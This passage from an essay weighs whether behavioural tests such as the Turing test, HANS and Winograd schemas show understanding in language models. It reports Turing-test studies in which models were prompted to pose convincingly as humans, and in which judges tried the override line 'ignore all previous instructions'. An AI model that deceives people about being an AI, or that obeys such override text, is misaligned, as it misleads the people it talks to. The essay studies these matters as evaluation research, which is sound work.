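Block imagines people writing the table's replies. McDermott replies that the judge would then be talking to those people after a delay. Suppose a single actor sits at the other end of the line and improvises as Aunt Bertha. This is plainly cheating, because a human is taking the machine's test. Now suppose several actors record replies to everything the judge might say next and play back the one that fits. They then record replies two exchanges ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the whole hour-long test before it begins. The judge is talking to actors at every step, so by McDermott's rules a table made this way can't enter the test.

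McDermott proposes another way to make Block's table. Suppose psychologists have written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, and that would think if any program could. Programmers often make software faster by having a computer work out some results in advance. A computer could do this to the Bertha program for every message the judge might send, then for every possible second message, and so on. Since the test lasts an hour, the process eventually ends, leaving a gigantic list of the form "if the judge has said this and then this, type that". This list is Block's table. Each rewriting step is mechanical and changes none of the replies. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible candidate.

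But working out Bertha's replies in advance means running the Bertha program on every possible conversation. If the program thinks when it runs, the thinking happened while the computer was compiling the list, and the finished list is a record of it. McDermott disqualified the actors' table for the same reason. His argument from small steps is also doubtful, because a series of small changes with no obvious break can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. McDermott does show that the table's lack of understanding is less obvious than it seems, because people tend to picture a clerk leafing through a book and then attribute the clerk's state of mind to the whole machine. But he gives little reason to think that the table understands anything.

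The philosopher Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, 2005). If so, the example supports some form of behaviourism. His argument requires the machine's behaviour to differ from a person's somewhere, and the natural place to look is after the hour the team prepared it for. Block replies that the team can prepare for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. He has a point if the question is what intelligence is, but a tester can withhold the test's length until the table has run out.

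### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument is better known than Block's and much broader. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man uses the rulebook to look up the shapes and choose other shapes to send back. Chinese speakers read these as excellent answers, but the man understands none of it. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that no program could be enough for understanding.

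The usual answer is the *systems reply*, which holds that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't persuade defenders of the systems reply, because they never claimed that the man himself understood Chinese. If you ask him in English whether he knows Chinese, he says no, but if you ask in Chinese, the answer that comes out is yes. Searle gives no independent reason to believe the English answer over the Chinese one.

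McDermott accuses Searle of picking out one part of a computer, imagining a person doing that part's job, and then attributing that person's ignorance to the computer. The same method would show that brains don't understand English, since no single brain cell does. Block takes a middle position, that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent and others are not, depending on whether their inner states affect one another as our mental states do.

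Searle's argument is of little use for judging particular systems, because it applies to every program, however it works. If it succeeds, neither testing a program nor examining its workings could show that it understands. Block's version is more useful because it gives an investigator something to look for inside the system.

### Similar outputs from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) apply this view to language models in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, who had argued from behaviour that current models have general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so the right output doesn't imply the same ability. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds also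 sorted pictures they had never seen before, but few would conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw their main evidence about language models from an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. However, when a source was controversial and the evidence about it was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge. The models usually gave a confident rating anyway, even when the input included a statement that the evidence was uncertain. They infer that the models produce a plausible answer instead of weighing the evidence.

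This is good evidence that the models and the people reached their ratings differently. But the evidence is itself behavioural, since the experimenters found the difference by looking at confidence and refusals as well as final ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into the underlying process. A match on final ratings gives little insight, but if the models had also hesitated where people hesitated and made the same mistakes, the case for a similar process would have been much stronger.

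An earlier paper, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), argues for the difference from the models' design. It divides human judgement into seven stages, from taking in the scene to weighing values, and argues that a language model has only a weak substitute for each. Its central claim is that a model produces text by a random walk. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure refers to truth, so on this account true and false sentences are both just draws from the same distribution.

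The description is accurate, but it leaves out how the model computes the probabilities, which is where any understanding would have to be. Block's machine fits the same description, since it too picks at random from the continuations that match the conversation so far. An observer could also describe a person's speech this way, by listing how likely she is to say each word next. Because the description fits a lookup table, a language model and a human being, we can't use it to determine which of them understands. Researchers have to examine what a particular model computes, for instance by using probes to read information from its internal activity.

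### How a system came to behave as it does

In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the inference from a computer's behaviour to its intelligence. He argued that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, and we know a good deal about where a computer's behaviour came from. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we ascribe it to others when we think they do something suitably similar to what we do. A person who answers well without a phone almost certainly does something similar, but we can't assume this of a computer, which had no childhood or schooling and was built by a large team of engineers. Maudlin would trust the same behaviour more in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

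He compares this to shopping for fruit. In a grocery, a quick look is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like apples.

A well-made wax apple looks right as often as a real one, so a glance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the apple is real. At a market stall where half the apples are wax, you should be only 50% sure that yours is real, and Maudlin is right that trusting the grocer's apples more would not be "bias". Likewise, a few good answers from a person can justify more confidence than the same answers from a machine.

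But a shopper at the stall can also bite the apple, and because wax fails that test, a successful bite settles the matter even there. Maudlin allows no similar test for machines. When another commenter asked whether a system that worked very differently from us could ever perform so well that he would count it as intelligent on performance alone, he answered "No, of course not", and cited the lookup table. The table proves that good output doesn't *guarantee* intelligence, but it leaves open whether output can ever make intelligence the best explanation. Someone who reasons from all the available evidence can't decide in advance that one kind will never be enough.

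Maudlin also says that the size of the table doesn't matter, since language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the universe. He is assuming that language models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci reports making a related complaint in a letter to *Nature*, that human minds and language models can't be compared directly. There is some truth in this, because people designed language models but not human minds. But a language model's designers chose the training procedure, not the methods the model learned from it. Testers can still use what the designers know about the training to decide which questions to avoid.

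### The claims about mathematics

By early 2026, models had produced correct proofs for a few of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that these proofs came mainly from rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. They also wrote that models at that time struggled with long chains of reasoning and relied heavily on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work.

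Since the autumn's results, this no longer describes the state of the art. The Riemann hypothesis is a well-known problem, and most of OpenAI's October proofs came from a single prompt. The general point still holds because it doesn't depend on the mathematics being weak. A system could prove a famous theorem through a process that has little in common with how a mathematician thinks, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings.

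Without these claims, however, the position no longer makes predictions. If different processes lead to different abilities, a critic can say in advance what a model will fail to do, and others can test it. But if the critic holds that the process is wrong whatever the system does, no result could count against the view, and it doesn't help anyone predict whether the system will get the next answer right. The view could still be true as an account of understanding, but its defenders would need to explain which processes count and why. "Richness" and "appropriately similar" are too vague to let anyone examine a machine and decide whether its process counts.

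## The case that a pass counts only if the test could expose shallow solutions

According to a third view of behavioural tests, good answers are evidence of understanding, but only if a shallow solution would have led to bad ones. A student who has noticed that the longest option on a multiple-choice paper is usually right, for example, can score well without knowing the subject. People who hold this view can recognise such a shortcut without defining understanding or deciding whether a perfect lookup table would understand anything. They do have to name a particular shallow solution and find questions that it gets wrong.

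### Clever Hans and the idea of a shortcut

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner. People unknowingly tensed as Hans tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them relax. He failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

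To expose Hans, Pfungst had to create a situation in which doing the sum and reading the questioner led to different answers. Harder sums would not have exposed him, because reading the questioner was no more difficult for long division than for two plus two.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same problem in neural networks, which learn from examples and are behind most modern AI. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of appearance.

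Developers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Any accidental pattern in the training examples is then likely to appear in the test too, however large the test is. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Its high score was therefore misleading about both its reliability and its understanding.

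### Three experiments on reading

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups of researchers tested whether programs that seemed to read almost as well as people were relying on shortcuts. The programs are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested their suspicion that models answered questions about Wikipedia passages by looking for a sentence that shared words with the question. They wrote a program that changes a question's names and numbers, attaches a made-up answer and turns the result into a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar and threw out any statement that contradicted the right answer. The program then added the statement to the end of the passage. One passage says that John Elway was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the question asks which quarterback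 was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the program tried up to five added sentences and kept the most harmful one. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models still lost about 29. Today's language models answer questions about passages like the one about Elway correctly.

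The second experiment used a test of arguments. Each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that makes the argument work. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the unstated assumption that it is bad to get wet. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded from the failure of simple programs that nobody could solve it just by looking at which words occur.

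*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed that a language model could score well on a test of argument comprehension without seeing the arguments. Each question gave a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and asked which assumption made the reason support the claim. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77% in its best run, while people without training averaged 80%. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, BERT still reached 71%, although no one can tell which assumption supports an argument they haven't seen. One clue was the word "not". In 64% of all the questions it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. In the test questions alone, that assumption was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used subtler clues as well.

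Niven and Kao removed these clues by adding a mirror image of every question. In one original question, the argument is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it, which assumes that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the mirror image, the conclusion is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording doesn't help predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

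Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion is fair for this model, which was trained on only 1,210 arguments, many of them containing verbal clues. But BERT might have learned more from better examples, and we can't infer anything from this result about the much larger models in use now.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted which wrong answers a shortcut would produce. Their models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, and they suspected the models of using three rules of thumb:

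- Under the *lexical overlap* rule, a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule wrongly accepts the step from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
- Under the *subsequence* rule, a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- Under the *constituent* rule, a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

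Training on the standard dataset encourages a model to learn these rules, because 2,158 of its examples support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

All four models tested, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score of 50% would have been, because a system that follows a bad rule gets nearly every one of these cases wrong. Paid participants also found HANS difficult and averaged 76%, but they did equally well on both halves, so they weren't using the rules. Three linguists averaged 97%.

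McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, and most of the models' errors disappeared. But when they left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT sometimes seemed to learn a new shortcut. After training on many passive sentences that didn't imply the sentences they were paired with, it scored 0% on passive sentences that did.

Later models have largely solved the lexical overlap part of HANS. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports scores of 99% for T5-11B and 98% for the much smaller DeBERTa-v3-Base. Size doesn't seem to be the main reason. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the far smaller RoBERTa after the same training.

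### The Winograd schema challenge

Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test designed to exclude shortcuts. His best-known question is what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but if you change "large" to "small", it is the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his 1972 thesis. He thought that a machine would need common sense to answer these questions, and that they would test understanding better than the Turing test.

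Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. He wouldn't have allowed a question about whether a racecar or a school bus "was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

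At a 2016 competition, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original Winograd schemas to 2018, at 57.1%. Language models then raised the score to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

The November record came from researchers who were trying to make the test harder. They paid members of the public to write WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, and filtered it to remove word-association clues. The set's size also made it good training material, and RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original schemas after training on it.

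Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped Levesque develop the challenge, don't think the winning models had common sense. One problem was that some word-association clues had survived. In one schema, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Human checkers found such clues in 37 of the 273 sentences. These clues can't explain the result by themselves, because even if RoBERTa got all 37 right, it must also have got about 89% of the others right.

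Less obvious clues may have helped too. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences so that they no longer made sense. RoBERTa still gave the original answer at least 60% of the time. That is above chance but well below its score on the real sentences, so such clues probably account for only part of its success.

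Kocijan and colleagues object more generally that the designers assumed a machine would have to solve the problems as people do. A person who knows that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase can use the same knowledge to pack a van or follow a story. A model trained on pronoun questions might use that knowledge only to work out what pronouns refer to. The challenge didn't test for this, and it didn't ask for explanations either, because nobody had a clear way to mark them. The pass therefore didn't settle the argument about understanding. Defenders of the models could say that no known clue explained most of the score, and sceptics could reply that nobody had checked whether the models could use the knowledge elsewhere.

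### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns the sceptics' point into a general account of when exams work. A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

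In their formal version, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly must understand it. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would and still answer them all correctly. This is called *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

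Mancoridis and colleagues say that keystones are valid for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary. An exam would still work if a model misunderstood a concept in a way no person would, as long as the misunderstanding led it to answer at least one question wrong.

To look for potemkins, they used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They misjudged whether something was an example about 28% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained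 an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. On average the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and marks it right. But they also count careless slips in answering or grading as misunderstandings, which raises the figure.

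*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study on several grounds. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The paper also doubles some error rates so that guessing scores 1, which makes them look worse. (The percentages here undo the doubling. The post also halves the 40% figures, apparently by mistake, since the paper didn't double those.)

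Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about memorised definitions. When they also required a model to classify some examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. The post's most serious criticism is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report a human error rate. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, comparisons with people can also be unfair to models, because people in experiments often get instructions and practice that models don't.

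The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses puzzles from ARC, a well-known reasoning test. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks for each rule: write it as a program, spot pairs that break it, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public puzzles. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tasks only 1–8% of the time.

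Part of this drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tasks. A solver with a 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. Beger and colleagues also ran most models at low reasoning settings, and they have no human scores for the five tasks. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. If it had a fixed misunderstanding of a rule, it should have failed the same puzzles each time, so some of its failures look more like slips. The low scores on the new puzzles are harder to explain in these ways. Even the best score, 8%, is what a solver would get with only a 60% chance of passing each task.

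Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, suggest why a model might be able to explain something but fail to use it. In people, the two abilities usually go together, so we treat one as a sign of the other. In a language model, many separate mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. A sound mechanism may control the answer to one question and be outweighed by worse ones on the next.

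If they are right, "potemkin" is a misleading name, because a model's correct definition may reflect some real understanding. But a correct definition is still weak evidence that the model can use the concept, so a tester who wants to know whether it can write a sonnet has to ask it for one.

### Whether this moves the goalposts

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that tests of intelligence change because people learn more about what intelligence is. This is a response to the objection that every time a machine passes a test, critics seem to decide the test was inadequate and write a harder one, as if to keep machines out. An earlier change of this kind came in the twentieth century, when, according to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), the spread of calculating machines led psychologists to give arithmetic less weight in intelligence tests.

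It can be reasonable to change your mind about a test after a machine passes it. A new kind of machine can make passing more common among systems that lack the ability being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence of that ability. Before calculators, anyone who could multiply large numbers quickly was probably good at reasoning about numbers. Once calculators existed, a correct product was no longer good evidence that whatever produced it could reason about numbers.

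Critics who dismiss a pass need separate evidence that the machine lacks the ability. Otherwise their argument is circular, because they assume that machines don't understand and conclude from the pass that the test must be bad. Pfungst had such evidence, because Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Niven and Kao had it too, since BERT could choose between assumptions without seeing the argument. The evidence about Winograd schemas is weaker, because the known clues explain only part of the score.

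It also matters whether critics objected to the test before a system passed it. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was helping to build the Winograd challenge, and predicted that people would find clever techniques to beat it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". His objection came eight years before RoBERTa's score, so it can't have been an excuse for dismissing that score.

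The objection that critics move the goalposts succeeds against those who count only failures. Anyone who took BERT's errors on HANS as evidence against understanding should take later models' scores of 98% and 99% as some evidence for it, or at least accept that those models don't rely on overlapping words. They can still suspect a different shortcut, but then they should say what it is and which questions a model using it would get wrong.

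## Does passing the Turing test show more than likeness to people?

In a Turing test, the judge has to decide which speaker is human, not which one understands the conversation. A program can therefore do well by sounding human, and some early programs did so with almost no other abilities.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, picks out keywords in what the user types and turns them into a stock reply. If you tell it you are worried about your exams, it may ask how long you have been worried about your exams. It has no information about exams, but people still credited it with human qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

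Expert judges tested programs every year in the Loebner Prize competition. After the first contest, Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. According to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), no program ever passed. Biever (2023) reports in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* that the contests stopped after 2019 because Hugh Loebner had died and the money had run out.

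Eugene Goostman, the program that fooled a third of its judges in 2014, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. This lowered the judges' expectations and made them easier to fool, because they could attribute clumsy English or gaps in general knowledge to the boy's age and background.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports three experiments in which people tried to tell an AI system from a person. Jones and Bergen released the first two as a preprint in March 2025, and Chen and colleagues later used the main result as evidence that language models have general intelligence.

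The first two experiments involved 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to pick out. The judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The software delayed the AI system's messages so that its speed wouldn't give it away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these rounds.

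The judge needs both a human and an AI speaker for a fair comparison. With only one speaker, the judge has to compare it with a general idea of what people are like, and may call nearly everyone human. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites a one-speaker test in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. GPT-4's score could look like a pass without the human score for comparison.

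Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They also included ELIZA as a check on the judges. If the judges couldn't tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot a language model would mean little.

Jones and Bergen gave each language model written instructions, known as a prompt. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and other facts the human players would know. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona because it had done best in earlier trials.

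The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
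| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in nearly three quarters of its games with the persona prompt, but in fewer than half with the minimal prompt. LLaMa-3.1 also lost most of its games with the minimal prompt. By the 30% standard that Goostman's promoters used, both models would pass even without the persona, and ELIZA would fall less than three percentage points short among the Prolific workers.

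The students were better than the Prolific workers at identifying each system as an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students had more in common with the people they were judging, and could ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch. The students still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

Five minutes is short, so the third experiment gave 205 Prolific workers fifteen minutes per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Across 396 games, GPT-5 with the persona prompt won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the models also succeed in longer conversations. The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa-3.1 had won 65% of the shorter games and ELIZA 27%, so both win rates fell by about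 ten points, though either drop alone could be due to chance.

### What the judges asked

In 61% of the five-minute games, the judge made small talk, for instance about the other speaker's job or day. In half of the games, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess problems that Turing imagined. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge asked each speaker roughly four questions. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went.

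Judges were most accurate when they used less common strategies, such as typing random letters or nonsense words, or trying to override the model's instructions with messages like "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. The models had trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love, so they could easily produce more.

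This suggests that training judges to use the rarer methods would make them harder to fool. But as Jones and Bergen point out, the people who thought of these methods may have been better judges anyway. A tester could find out by teaching the methods to half of the judges, chosen at random, and seeing whether they did better than the rest.

Even if the training worked, it might not make the test better at detecting understanding. If a model stops imitating a person when told to ignore its instructions, the judge learns how it handles instructions. Its developers could train it to resist such messages, and it would then fool more judges without understanding anything new.

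### What a 73% win rate measures

With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o can explain a proof or summarise a contract, while ELIZA can only reuse the user's words in its replies. If the win rate measured understanding, GPT-4o should have been far ahead.

The effect of the persona also suggests that the test measures likeness to people. GPT-4.5 has the same training and knowledge with either prompt, but its win rate rose from 36% to 73% when the prompt told it what sort of person to imitate. The low scores with the minimal prompt are poor evidence that the models lack understanding, because instructions can bring out an existing ability. But the persona brought out an ability to seem like an ordinary young person.

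In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. He adds that they can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

Jones and Bergen favour reading the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness. More exactly, they think it measures how well a speaker matches the judge's idea of a person and avoids the judge's idea of a machine. This explains how a program could seem more human than people do. It also explains why a few judges chose ELIZA as the human, thinking it was too rude to be an AI.

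On this reading, it is odd to count GPT-4.5's result as a success. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Its conversations therefore differed from people's in a way that judges noticed but misread. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ from one another in how human they seem. If two people competed to seem human, one of them might also win most of the time.

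They also reject the claim that the models won by tricks alone. Each game compares a model directly with a person, so to win half of its games, the model has to seem more human than its opponent in half of them. This argument works only if judges look past the tricks. If a judge decides on the basis of slang and typos, a model with the right slang can beat a person who writes in full sentences, and the person's understanding has no effect on the result.

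Winning does take some competence, because the models have to give relevant replies to whatever the judge types. ELIZA's poor record shows that stock phrases usually aren't enough, so a win is evidence that a model's mechanism is less crude than ELIZA's. It is much weaker evidence that the model can use what it says about a subject, because a fluent system without that ability could probably still answer four questions about its day.

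### Imitation in six different tasks

A larger study shows more directly that imitating people and performing well are different abilities. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. The six tasks were captioning pictures, associating words, holding a conversation, naming the main colour of a picture, listing the objects in a picture, and looking around a picture while a device tracked the viewer's eyes. The judges, 1,916 people and 10 AI systems, tried to tell the human answers from the machine ones in 72,191 tests.

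The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* scores detection by averaging the share of human answers that judges correctly called human and the share of machine answers they correctly called machine. Guessing gives 50%. Human judges scored 57% on captions and conversations, 53% on word associations, and between 56% and 58% on the three visual tasks.

Many of the systems were already old at the time, and some of the best imitators weren't the most capable. Blenderbot, an early chatbot, was slightly better at passing for human than the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Judges took conversations between AI systems that included Blenderbot for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two real people. Among the captioning systems, GIT wrote more accurate captions than BLIP, but BLIP's captions passed for human more often. This comparison covered only nine captioning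 systems, so it can't establish how accuracy and imitation are related in general, but it does show that a more accurate system can be worse at passing for human.

The judges in these tests read finished answers and couldn't ask their own questions. When Zhang and colleagues ran a live version with a judge, a person and GPT-3.5, the judges were right every time. The model sometimes revealed that it was an AI program when refusing a question, and its reply times and message lengths differed from those of people typing on phones. When the researchers instead used LLaMA-3-70B and disabled its safeguards, the judges made some mistakes, but fewer in longer conversations.

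Rathi and colleagues also found that people reading Turing test transcripts do worse than the people who asked the questions. They showed students 500 transcripts from earlier live tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges. The two groups came from different populations, so this may exaggerate the benefit of asking the questions. Still, only a questioner can follow up a suspicious answer.

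The evidence on expert judges is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but not human ones. The researchers also trained ordinary judges by telling them after each practice answer whether they were right, but any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

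### Deception, mistakes and human experience

Many critics object to imitation as a goal. The machine has to pretend to be human, while the human only has to be honest. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". A machine would fail if it truthfully said it wasn't human, even if it understood a subject perfectly.

A machine can also fail the Turing test by performing too well. Kabbach argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the test is about average human intelligence, so a machine needs to make the mistakes that ordinary people make. He thought models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass because their developers want correct answers, though he accepted that someone could build a model to make such mistakes. Jones and Bergen's results fit this argument. The models usually lost unless they were prompted to act like an ordinary young person, and one of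 the judges' more reliable reasons for calling a speaker human was that the speaker didn't know something an AI would know.

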